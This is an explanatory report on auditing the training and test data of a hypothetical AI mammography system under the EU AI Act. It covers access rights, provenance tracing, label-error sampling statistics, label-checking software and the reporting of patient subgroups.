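It fits the mammography system less well. When the paper discusses data quality in high-risk systems, it cites Articles 10, 13 and 17 of the AI Act, but not the rights of access in Article 74(12) and Annex VII. Those rights cover the complete datasets, so on paper European law already permits the access that the researchers find missing. A notified body can also refuse the certificate, whereas a shopper who distrusts a label can only buy another brand.

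As with food labels, these rights protect nobody if authorities do not use them, and it is doubtful whether supervisors have the staff to do so. Food inspectors could at least buy a carton of juice and measure the vitamins, but no laboratory can test a finished model to verify the 200,000 examinations used to train it.

The paper is too optimistic in treating access to the full dataset as the highest level of openness. A complete copy of the mammography data contains the labels but not the evidence needed to check them. If a hospital recorded a cancer as benign, an auditor with every file would see only the wrong label. To find the mistake, the auditor would need the pathology report, which is still at the hospital. Auditors therefore need a way to trace the data back to its sources.

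The researchers also point out that representative training data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because engineers can give more weight to rare cases during training. This supports the American emphasis on test results and is a good reason for European auditors with little time to start with the test data. Good test data can expose the effects of poor training data, but flawed test data can hide them.

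### Five ways to look at a dataset

An auditor can get access to training data in several ways, which differ in what the auditor can establish and how a dishonest company could exploit them. One is a secure environment, a closed computer workspace where the auditor can analyse data but not copy them out.

| Method | What it can establish | How a company could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | Whether the company's account is complete and consistent | Describe checks that nobody carried out |
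| Inspecting on site | Whether staff, logs and storage systems match the account | Prepare staff and systems for an announced visit |
| Querying remotely | Counts, gaps, duplicates and the details of individual records | Connect the auditor to a cleaned copy |
| Working in a secure environment | Results of the auditor's own analyses, including of images | Load different data from those used in training |
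| Having the company run the auditor's code | Totals and error counts where data cannot move | Run the code on selected records or alter the results |

In all five, the company can influence which files the auditor sees. Hashes can partly remedy this. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. Before training, the company would calculate a hash for every image and label and deposit the list with its notified body. An auditor could later recalculate the hashes to check whether the files have changed. The hashes would not show that the company trained its model on those files and no others.

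*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* distinguishes between checking that the disclosed data were used to train the model and checking that the company disclosed all of its training data. An auditor can try to do the first by, for example, testing whether the model responds differently to the disclosed data than to data it has not seen. The second is much harder. If a company hides 20,000 examinations from a hospital with unreliable labels and discloses the other 180,000, every file the auditor opens will be genuine, but the labels will look more reliable overall than they are. The best evidence of the missing files may be outside the dataset, in invoices, contracts, data transfer logs, or a training log that records more examinations than the company disclosed.

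Test data are easier to tie to the company's claims, because the auditor can run the finished model on them and check whether it gets the reported score. If it does not, the company has changed the model, the data or the score.

Running the auditor's code at the company is the weakest option for detecting deliberate fraud, but the auditor can strengthen it. The code can return a hash for each record it processes, and the auditor can add records with known faults to see whether the code reports them. The auditor can also ask for a number that someone else can confirm, such as how many cancers one hospital contributed in 2019, and then check it with that hospital.

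The fines for lying are a weak deterrent for small companies. A company that gives an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros would therefore risk at most 20,000 euros, which is probably far less than the price of a new dataset and would hurt it less than losing its certificate.

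### How to trace a dataset to its sources

An audit usually starts with a datasheet, a structured description of a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It covers why the dataset was created, what it contains, how the data were collected and cleaned, and who maintains the dataset. Annex IV of the AI Act names datasheets as part of the technical documentation, where relevant.

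A datasheet is the company's own statement, so an auditor has to compare it with documents that other people wrote. An auditor could check the mammography system's datasheet as follows.

1. List every source. The company names each hospital, data broker and public collection, with the number of examinations and the dates of transfer. The auditor compares this list with contracts, invoices and transfer logs. Suppose it shows six hospitals and one broker, which together supplied 265,000 examinations.

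2. Check the legal basis for each source. The auditor reads the agreement, any ethics approval or permit, and the company's grounds under the GDPR. A hospital may have released its images for academic research only, in which case the company cannot simply put them into a commercial product. If the hospital later withdraws them, a dataset that passed its audit may no longer be representative.

3. Account for every exclusion. The company used 240,000 examinations for training and testing, so it must explain the other 25,000. Suppose it removed 5,000 for poor image quality, and these include 90 cancers. At the usual 6 per 1,000 there would be 30. The company has then removed a group with three times the expected number of cancers, perhaps because those images were hard to read, and both the model and its test would miss some of the cases that radiologists most need help with.

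4. Reconstruct the versions. Each correction or deletion needs a date, a reason and the name of the person who made it. The auditor must also be able to tell which version produced the model on sale. Otherwise the company might present version 7 of its dataset while hospitals use a model trained on version 4.

5. Trace a random sample back to the hospitals. The auditor draws it from the list of examinations used in training and testing. The company supplies the coded patient numbers, and hospital staff, who hold the key, find the originals without revealing names to the auditor. They confirm the date, the machine, the woman's age and the recorded diagnosis.

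Tracing about 300 records without a failure would support the acceptance sheet's 99% limit, as in the inspection of heart valves. But a hospital that supplied 5% of the examinations would contribute only about 15 of those records, so the auditor could easily miss serious problems there. The auditor should trace extra records from small sources and from the broker.

### When the data are out of reach

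Some hospitals do not let images leave the building. A company can still train on them by sending its model to each hospital and collecting only the updated parameters, a method called federated learning. The company then has no dataset of its own to hand over, but Article 74(12) makes no exception for this. It should therefore secure access in advance, through a contract with each hospital that lets auditors work on the hospital's computers or run their code there. A company that agrees to a contract without this clause will be unable to prove its data quality, and a notified body could reasonably treat that as a failure to show compliance.

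Deletion causes a similar problem. The technical documentation that the company must keep describes the data but need not include the images. Hospital agreements often require the company to delete its copies when a project ends, and the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The AI Act's own rules also conflict, because a company that uses sensitive data to look for bias must delete them once it has corrected the bias, and an auditor who arrives later cannot repeat the analysis.

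The Commission's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises to retain data, but national authorities lack this power for devices. A company that deletes its copy of the data can limit the damage by keeping the coded list of examinations, their hashes, and the exact query that selected them. Hospitals usually keep the originals for years, so an auditor could rebuild much of the dataset and compare the hashes. If the hospitals have also deleted their files, only new tests on fresh data can help.

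A company that buys a dataset may not know its sources. The broker can treat the names of its hospitals as a trade secret, and it is not the provider under the AI Act. It may also have combined collections that contain the same images. A buyer should insist on the names of the original hospitals and a right to audit them, or at least on the broker disclosing the names to an independent auditor in confidence. Without either, the broker's examinations fail the acceptance sheet's requirement on origin, regardless of image quality.

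The most difficult case is a medical product built on a general-purpose model, whose developer trained it on a broad range of data for many uses. The mammography company may have adapted such a model with its own 200,000 examinations while knowing almost nothing about the original training data. Annex IV requires the company to explain how it used and modified a pre-trained model. It is unclear whether Article 10 also covers the data used to train the original model. The act defines training data as data used to fit the parameters of "an AI system", and a company could argue that the original training produced a model, not a system.

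Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025. The summary describes sources but does not identify individual scans. A supervisor who cannot finish an investigation without more information, and has made all appropriate efforts to get it elsewhere, can ask the AI Office for it under Article 75(3). The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. That article gives notified bodies no equivalent route, so the organisation that decides whether the product may be sold has less access than the supervisor who investigates it later.

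The gap matters most for testing. If the general-purpose model has already seen a public collection of mammograms, a test on that collection may measure recall more than the ability to read new mammograms. The company can avoid this, even without knowing what the model was trained on, by testing on mammograms that hospitals took after the model's release and never published.

### What the European Health Data Space could add

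Regulation (EU) 2025/327 created the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records across the EU and reusing them for research and other permitted purposes, including training AI. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. A company will apply to a public health data access body for a permit, then work on the data in a secure environment. It will be able to take out only results that contain no personal data.

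The main benefit for an auditor is that a public body would hold its own record of what the company received, so the company could not so easily leave 20,000 awkward examinations out of its account. The body deletes the data within six months of the permit's expiry, but it may keep the formula it used to assemble the dataset if the company asks. An auditor could then rebuild the dataset, though perhaps not exactly, because patients can opt out of reuse in the meantime. Supervisors could also apply for data of their own to test products, because regulatory work is a permitted purpose.

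The regulation also introduces a data quality and utility label. On it, hospitals and other data holders will describe a dataset's documentation and provenance, its completeness and accuracy, the population it covers, and how they manage and check quality. The label is required for datasets created with public funding and voluntary for others. An access body that suspects a label is inaccurate must investigate and can revoke it.

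Such labels would give the auditor a useful second account to compare with the company's datasheet. The auditor would still need the provenance check, because a label describes the hospital's collection, not what the company selected from it. A company could take a well-documented archive and keep only the clearest images. The label also depends largely on what the hospital knows about its own records, and a hospital that never learned of a missed cancer cannot report it.

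### Proofs of what a model was trained on

Cryptography might eventually let a company prove which data it used without showing them to anyone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* lists this as a direction for research. The company would commit to a dataset before training, much as with the deposited hashes, and then prove mathematically that every training step used only data from that set. This would address undisclosed training data, the case that ordinary audits handle worst.

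Existing methods are either insecure or slow. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed *Proof-of-Learning* in 2021. The developer saves the model's state at intervals during training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps to check that they lead from one saved state to the next. Repeated training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and someone can exploit that tolerance to cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes such attacks.

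Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues achieved a much stronger guarantee in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Their prototype took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a fairly small network with 10 million parameters. The mammography data contain 800,000 images, at four per examination, so one pass through them would require 50,000 such steps. Proving that pass would take about 17 months at the same speed, and training usually needs many passes.

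Secure hardware is closer to practical use. The company would train its model inside a sealed part of a processor, which certifies the code it is running before anyone releases data to it. The auditor then has to trust the hardware manufacturer as well as the code.

These methods also depend on exact copies. If a hospital saves the same mammogram in a different format, its hash changes, and a system that compares hashes treats it as a new image. A proof of training cannot detect a wrong label either, because the company would have committed to the label along with the image.

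## Checking the labels by sampling

One radiologist would need about two years to reread all 200,000 examinations at one minute each. An auditor therefore checks a random sample of the labels and uses it to estimate the error rate of the rest. The estimate is only as reliable as the evidence the auditor checks the labels against, and every source of medical labels has weaknesses.

### How medical labels go wrong

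The cheapest way to label X-rays is to have software search radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. Researchers used this method to label ChestXray14, a public collection of 112,120 American chest X-rays. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 images for each label and accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding. Even by this lenient rule, only 70% of the "enlarged heart" labels and 14% of the "emphysema" labels were right. Most of the patients labelled "emphysema" had air trapped under the skin, which doctors also call emphysema, rather than the lung disease.

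The software can also misread a sentence that rules a disease out. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to judge 120 images from each of two other American collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the sampled labels from each collection. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The sample contained equal numbers of common and rare findings, so these figures are not error rates for the whole collections.

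Even software that reads radiology reports perfectly cannot label a finding the radiologist left out. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) selected MIMIC-CXR images in which radiologists had confirmed 1,080 enlarged hearts. The dataset's labels identified 14 of them. In 95% of the missed cases, the report had not mentioned the heart's size, perhaps because the doctors were treating something more urgent.

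In the other audit of MIMIC-CXR, the two radiologists confirmed 80% and 95% of the "enlarged heart" labels. The two audits' results are compatible because Rafferty and Rajan started from images that had the label, whereas Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues started from hearts that were enlarged. Most uses of a label can be correct even when nearly all the images that should have it don't. Similarly, an auditor who checked only the images labeled "cancer" in the mammography data would learn nothing about missed cancers.

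Some newer datasets use a language model to help produce the labels. One is MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether AI can calculate medical scores from patient notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) argues that such labels are estimates that can be wrong and need systematic checking whichever model helped produce them, since even the most capable models of 2025 made errors on clinical tasks.

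A label from a single radiologist avoids these problems but includes that person's mistakes. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites everyday error rates of 3 to 5%, and disagreement between readers of nearly 25% in some tasks. A panel catches individual mistakes, but its members all look at the same image, so they will all miss a cancer that the image does not show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of 44 AI studies in dental imaging, found that 34 had compared the AI with a reading of the same image or with a reference that the reviewers could not determine.

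Biopsy is better evidence because a pathologist examines the tissue itself, but it is still fallible. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures on how often pathologists repeated their diagnosis when they re-examined, after six months, breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. They did so for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells. Doctors take biopsies only when they suspect something, so almost none of the women labelled "no cancer" will have had one.

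For those women, the label comes from follow-up and depends heavily on how long the follow-up lasts. In one New York dataset, described in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), a breast counts as negative if no pathology report within 120 days mentions a finding. A Canadian screening dataset requires at least two years without a cancer appearing between screenings, according to *TRUST* (2026). In the Swedish data that Schurz, Solander and colleagues used in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025), the same radiologists' readings had detected 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the examination, 73% of those diagnosed within 24 months and 33% within 48 months.

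A short follow-up leaves out cancers that the radiologist missed, and a long one includes cancers that had not begun when the image was taken. The auditor and the company must agree on the length of follow-up before either can call a label wrong. Whether the software should predict "cancer within two years" at all is a separate question.

### How many records to check

Suppose the supervisor tolerates up to 5% wrong labels. This is much looser than the limits on the acceptance sheet, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If a share *p* of all labels is wrong and the auditor draws *n* at random, the binomial distribution gives the chance of finding exactly *k* wrong ones:

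P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* records from *n*. The size of the whole dataset does not appear in the formula. It would matter if the auditor drew a large part of the data, but not for a few hundred records out of 200,000.

The simplest rule is to accept the dataset only if the sample contains no errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the chance that *n* records are all labeled correctly is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at 59 records (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). With a sample of that size, a dataset with 5% or more wrong labels would pass at most one time in twenty, which is what 95% confidence means here. The chance that a dataset that passes is good also depends on how many bad datasets companies submit, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

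Under this rule, a single error fails the dataset, so a dataset with only 1% errors would fail 45% of the time. The auditor can allow some errors by checking more records. To allow up to five, the auditor adds the probabilities of zero to five errors at *p* = 0.05 and finds the smallest sample for which the sum is at most 0.05. The sum is 0.0507 with 207 records and 0.0492 with 208, so the auditor needs to check 208.

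| True share of wrong labels | Passes with 59 records, none wrong | Passes with 208 records, at most 5 wrong | Passes with 1,000 records, at most 38 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 17% | 41% | 94% |
| 4% | 9% | 16% | 41% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

All three tests are about equally good at stopping a dataset with 5% errors, but they differ in how often they reject acceptable data. A dataset with 3% errors is within the tolerance, yet it would fail the 208-record test about six times in ten and the 1,000-record test less than one time in ten. Checking more records mostly protects the company, which is a reason to let it ask for the larger sample.

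A company must make any request about the sample before the audit starts, because if it could demand a fresh sample of 59 after every failure, a dataset with 5% errors would have a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Factory inspectors first used this kind of test to accept or reject batches of goods. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* describes the usual design, which sets two error rates, one clearly acceptable and one clearly unacceptable, and limits the risk of a wrong decision at each.

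Supervisors have a precedent in public health. In *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012) tested the method on HIV clinics whose records the health ministry had been checking in full every quarter. The team drew 76 patient cards per clinic, compared them with the clinic's register, and marked the clinic for full review if seven or more disagreed. Of the 19 clinics, all 16 with good records passed, and the only one with clearly poor records failed. Sampling would have cut the checking time from 28.5 hours to about 8.

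Supervisors who checked every record in the Malawian data found 210 wrong patient outcomes. In 58% of these cases, both the card and the register were wrong, often because a patient had stopped coming and staff had updated neither. Comparing the company's labels with the hospital's own records would miss errors of this kind, because a correctly copied label is still wrong if the recorded diagnosis was wrong.

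### Sampling rare findings

A simple random sample of the mammography data would contain hardly any cancers. Only 1,200 of the 200,000 examinations are cancer cases, so a sample of 208 would include 1.25 on average, and 29% of such samples would include none, in which case the auditor could pass the dataset without checking any "cancer" labels.

Stratified sampling solves this by drawing separately from each group. For the "cancer" labels, the acceptance sheet's limit of 1% requires checking 299 records and finding no errors, as in the inspection of heart valves. Slightly fewer would be enough, because 299 is a quarter of the group. For the "no cancer" labels, the limit of 0.1% requires checking 2,995 records and finding no errors. Matching these labels against the cancer registry is more practical, since it can cover all 198,800 examinations at once and leave only the conflicts for the radiologists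 to investigate.

The auditor needs to weight the results from the two groups before combining them. Suppose the auditor checks 300 labels in each group and finds 30 wrong "cancer" labels (10%) and 3 wrong "no cancer" labels (1%). "Cancer" labels make up only 0.6% of the dataset, so the overall error rate is 0.006 × 10% + 0.994 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Without weighting, it would come out as 33 errors in 600, or 5.5%. The auditor should still report the two rates separately, since the acceptance sheet sets a limit for each.

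The sample should also be stratified by hospital. To save travel, an auditor might check 104 records at each of only two of the six hospitals. The total would still be 208, but the calculation would no longer hold, because the auditor could not discover that a third hospital had attached its diagnoses to the wrong patient numbers.

### When the reviewers are wrong

So far we have assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they catch 90% of wrong labels and mistakenly reject 3% of right ones. In a dataset with 2% errors, they would reject 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7% of the labels. More than half of those rejections would be mistakes.

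This dataset would pass the 208-record test 76% of the time with perfect reviewers, but only 7% of the time with these reviewers. A larger sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated error rate. Re-reading images is nearly useless for checking the 0.1% limit on "no cancer" labels, because about 97% of the labels that reviewers rejected would be correct.

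If the auditor knows how accurate the reviewers are, a formula named after Rogan and Gladen corrects the result. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the reviewers catch, and specificity is the share of right labels that they accept:

true error rate = (apparent error rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 2%. The auditor can also adjust the pass mark. A dataset with 5% errors would appear to have 7.35%, so the limit for a sample of 1,000 rises from 38 rejected labels to 59. A dataset with 3% errors would then pass about seven times in ten, compared with more than nine times in ten if the reviewers were perfect.

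The correction depends on knowing the reviewers' accuracy. To measure it, the auditor can mix in records whose labels are known to be right or wrong, without telling the reviewers which records these are. A small test is not enough, because it can leave the corrected figure very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study of the HIV test's accuracy had included only 32 people without HIV.

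By their variance formula, an auditor who checked 1,000 mammography labels and tested the reviewers on 100 wrong labels and 100 right ones could estimate a 2% error rate only to within 4 points. If the test used 1,000 right labels instead of 100, the margin would shrink to about 2 points.

The formula can give a negative error rate, a weakness that Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. If the reviewers rejected 2% of the labels in the example, the corrected rate would be −1.1%. A negative rate suggests that the sample was unrepresentative by chance or that the reviewers were more accurate than their test indicated, so the auditor should not simply round it up to zero.

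Double reading leaves fewer reviewer mistakes to correct. Two reviewers judge each record separately, ideally without seeing the original label. If they disagree, a third person decides or the two discuss the record until they agree. This step is called adjudication. If three reviewers were each as accurate as those in the example and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 97% of wrong labels and reject only 0.3% of right ones. A dataset with 2% errors would then appear to have 2.2%. Real reviewers will do worse, because the same difficult images tend to mislead all of them.

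A report on double reading should state how often the reviewers agreed, but the raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two reviewers each reject 10 of 1,000 labels and never choose the same one. They agree on 98% of the records and on none of the errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

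Two people who each reject 1% of records at random would agree on 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of them, so kappa here is about −0.01. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In an audit of 1,555 randomly chosen images of digestive tissue, *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* reports a kappa of 0.82 between the experts and the original labels. For the enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR, kappa was 0.011. We can't tell from either number who is right, and two reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake.

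### Software that looks for suspicious labels

Random sampling finds few errors when errors are rare, so engineers often use software to choose which labels to check. The best-known method is confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). Engineers train a model on part of the data, use it to score the rest for cancer, and rotate the parts until every examination has a score from a model that did not train on it. The software then calculates the average score among examinations labelled "cancer". If that average is 0.7, an examination labelled "no cancer" that scores 0.8 is probably mislabelled. The software estimates the number of wrong labels by counting such cases for both labels, and can rank them so that reviewers start with the most suspicious.

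The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, not on the particular image. Mammography breaks this assumption, because radiologists are more likely to miss a faint cancer in dense tissue than an obvious one. The model also learns from the labels it is supposed to check. If faint cancers are consistently labeled healthy in the archive, the model will learn to label them the same way and won't flag those labels as errors.

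In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. Paid online workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. For ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the rate was about 6%.

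That was a minimum, because nobody had yet checked the labels the software had not flagged. Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures from both groups and found label errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the unflagged group was about eight times larger, it contained most of the errors, and the estimate for the whole set rose to nearly 20%.

So an auditor cannot estimate a dataset's error rate from the flagged records. Taking the 41% as the rate for all of ImageNet would have given more than twice the true rate, while counting only the confirmed errors among the flagged pictures gave less than a third of the true rate. Any selection that depends on a model's mistakes has the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models tend to get wrong, and found that 32% of the checkable pictures had no correct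 label.

Later tests also found that the software's own estimates were too low. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), researchers reviewed all 40,000 test pages in a collection of scanned documents and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8%. Confident learning had estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* reports that the method also misses many wrong labels in medical imaging, especially when those labels have already degraded the model.

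The software is still useful for repairing training data. In *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026), a model trained on cleaned gut images reached 93.8% accuracy, up from 91.0%. For an audit, reviewers can treat the flagged and unflagged records as two strata, draw a random sample from each, and apply the weighting described above.

Reviewers also need some undisputed records among the suspicious ones. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, three experts judged 44 images where a model and the label disagreed, mixed with 40 where they agreed. The experts overturned 9 of the disputed labels and 5 of the 20 negative labels that the model had agreed with. Those five may be the experts' mistakes or labeling errors that the model had learned to repeat, but reviewing only the disputed images would not have revealed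 them.

Test data need more caution. If the company deletes every test examination whose label the software finds suspicious, it removes many of the cases its model gets wrong, and the score rises even if the labels were right. A human reviewer should confirm each correction against biopsy or follow-up, and the company should report the score before and after. Leaving errors in place can also mislead. On the ImageNet pictures with wrong labels, the model that ranked first of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th after Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, because it had reproduced more of the mistakes than its rivals.

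## Checking which patients are missing or mismeasured

A dataset can leave out some of the women whose mammograms the software will read, even if every label is correct. An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the dataset with the population in the intended purpose, and then measuring how well the software works for each group. Measuring this requires far more cancer cases than most test sets contain.

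### Comparing the dataset with the population

The auditor should get figures on the intended population, women aged 50 to 69 who attend routine screening, from the screening programme. Census data would be a poor substitute because they include women who never attend.

The auditor then compares the dataset with the programme by age, ethnicity, stage of disease, hospital, equipment and period. For most other medical systems, the comparison should also include sex. Stage is easy to overlook, but images from a specialist cancer centre show more large tumours than a screening programme normally finds. Large tumours are easier to see, so the software's test results will look too good. A cancer registry can provide data on the usual mix of tumour sizes. Period matters because images from 2012 may match today's women in age but come from machines that hospitals have since replaced.

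The auditor should also compare the women with cancer separately from the rest. Suppose one manufacturer's machines produce 20% of the programme's mammograms and 20% of the test data. The data meet the acceptance sheet's limit on population mix. But if all the test images from those machines came from a hospital that supplied only healthy women, the test can't show whether the software finds cancers on that manufacturer's images. The auditor would find this gap only by checking the sheet's separate requirement for cancers in each group.

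### How many cancers each group needs

The most important result for each group is the software's sensitivity, which here means the share of cancers that it finds. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly this many cancers from the group:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3, so the auditor needs 139 cancer cases. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reach the same number for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. They judged 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets probably too small to compare men with women.

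A random sample rarely contains enough cases from a small group. If 1% of screened women have cancer and a group makes up 5% of the population, only one examination in 2,000 is of a woman in that group who has cancer, and the auditor would need about 280,000 examinations to get enough cases. At the company's rate of 6 cancers per 1,000, the auditor would need about 463,000, almost twice as many as the company has. The last column of the table below uses that lower rate.

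| Cancers in the group | Found by the software | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | Random examinations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22 | 74% to 98% | 80,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 167,000 |
| 139 | 125 | 84% to 94% | 463,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 1,667,000 |

The acceptance sheet's minimum of 50 cancers per group is therefore a compromise. If the software finds 45 of the 50, the auditor can rule out a sensitivity of 70% but not 80%.

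Comparing two groups takes more cases. If the true sensitivities are 90% and 80%, a test with 139 cancers in each group would miss the difference about one time in three. With about 200 in each, it would miss it one time in five. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the software works equally well for everyone and the auditor runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent gap is 64%. The auditor should name the groups before seeing the results and check any surprising gap on new data.

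A good average is no substitute for these figures. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a group could have when the overall sensitivity is *S* and the group's share is *x*:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

The formula assumes that every missed case falls in that group. For one chest X-ray product, studies reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. Sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% without changing the average, though nobody has shown that it is. Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of people with the disease, not of all patients.

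The mammography test data contain about 240 cancers, so software with a sensitivity of 90% misses about 24 of them. About 24 of the cancers are in women with extremely dense breasts. The company could therefore truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity even if the software missed every cancer in these women.

The company therefore has to deliberately collect cases from small groups. It could use a cancer registry to find every screened woman in the group who developed cancer over several years, including those whose cancers the radiologists missed, and then retrieve their mammograms. If hospitals choose the cases, they may send the clearest ones. The company also needs mammograms from healthy women in the same groups and hospitals to measure false alarms. Before quoting an overall result, it must weight the groups by their true shares, as with the label samples.

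### What developers disclose

Public documents seldom describe the patients whose data were used to validate a device. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues published a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2023. According to *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), only 3.6% of the public summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity, 81.6% gave no ages, and 99.1% gave no socioeconomic information.

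Reporting is somewhat better for newer devices. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices from 2024. But a summary can list patients by ethnicity without saying how the device performed for each group. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found such results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 to July 2023.

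Salih and colleagues report that the share of summaries with evidence on fairness, such as results by group, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. Those percentages overstate how common such evidence is, because the researchers had already excluded 586 of 1,105 summaries for containing no relevant evidence on any of their criteria. Across all 1,105, about 12% contained evidence on fairness. Companies may also have given the FDA more information than the public summaries contain, so these reviews measure what a hospital can find out before buying.

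The scientific literature does not supply the missing information. Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies of commercial radiology products and found that only 77 reported both patient numbers and results by sex, age or ethnicity. For mammography, 10 of 62 studies gave results by group. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to do so than older ones. HealthDay (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered prospective trial. Of the 34 trials they found, 27% reported any analysis by group and three reported race or ethnicity, according to epocrates.

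When researchers do compare groups, they often find differences. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which 9 of 11 studies of AI for heart disease found significant gaps between racial or ethnic groups. That share may overstate how common such gaps are in medical AI generally, since researchers are more likely to publish their results when they find a gap.

The main attempt to improve this reporting is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Under the recommendations, people who assemble a dataset should describe who is in it and who is missing, how they determined attributes such as ethnicity, and what limitations they know of. People who use the data to build or test a system should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse results, measure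 performance for each, and report what they did about any gaps.

For the mammography archive, a hospital would state whether women reported their own ethnicity or a receptionist guessed it. The company would explain why it tested separately for breast density and ethnicity but not, for example, for disability. The recommendations treat disclosing a limitation as valuable and failing to disclose one as a defect. That gives hospitals a reason to be candid, but it also means that a company could describe a serious gap fully and still not fix it. STANDING Together sets no pass marks, so a supervisor would still need the acceptance sheet.

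### Attributes that nobody recorded

An auditor cannot count the members of a group if nobody recorded who belongs to it. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 open collections containing 106,950 images. Only 1.3% of the images came with the patient's ethnicity and 2.1% with the skin type, which dermatologists grade on the Fitzpatrick scale from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Of the 2,436 images with a known skin type, including those from one collection that reported it only for the set as a whole, ten showed type V and one showed type VI.

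Nobody can tell from these 11 images how many of the roughly 104,000 others show dark skin, because the few collections that recorded skin type may not be typical. The collections' places of origin suggest the number is low. Of the 14 that named a country, 11 came exclusively from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa. A later review, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), identified 35 public collections, only three of which included skin tone.

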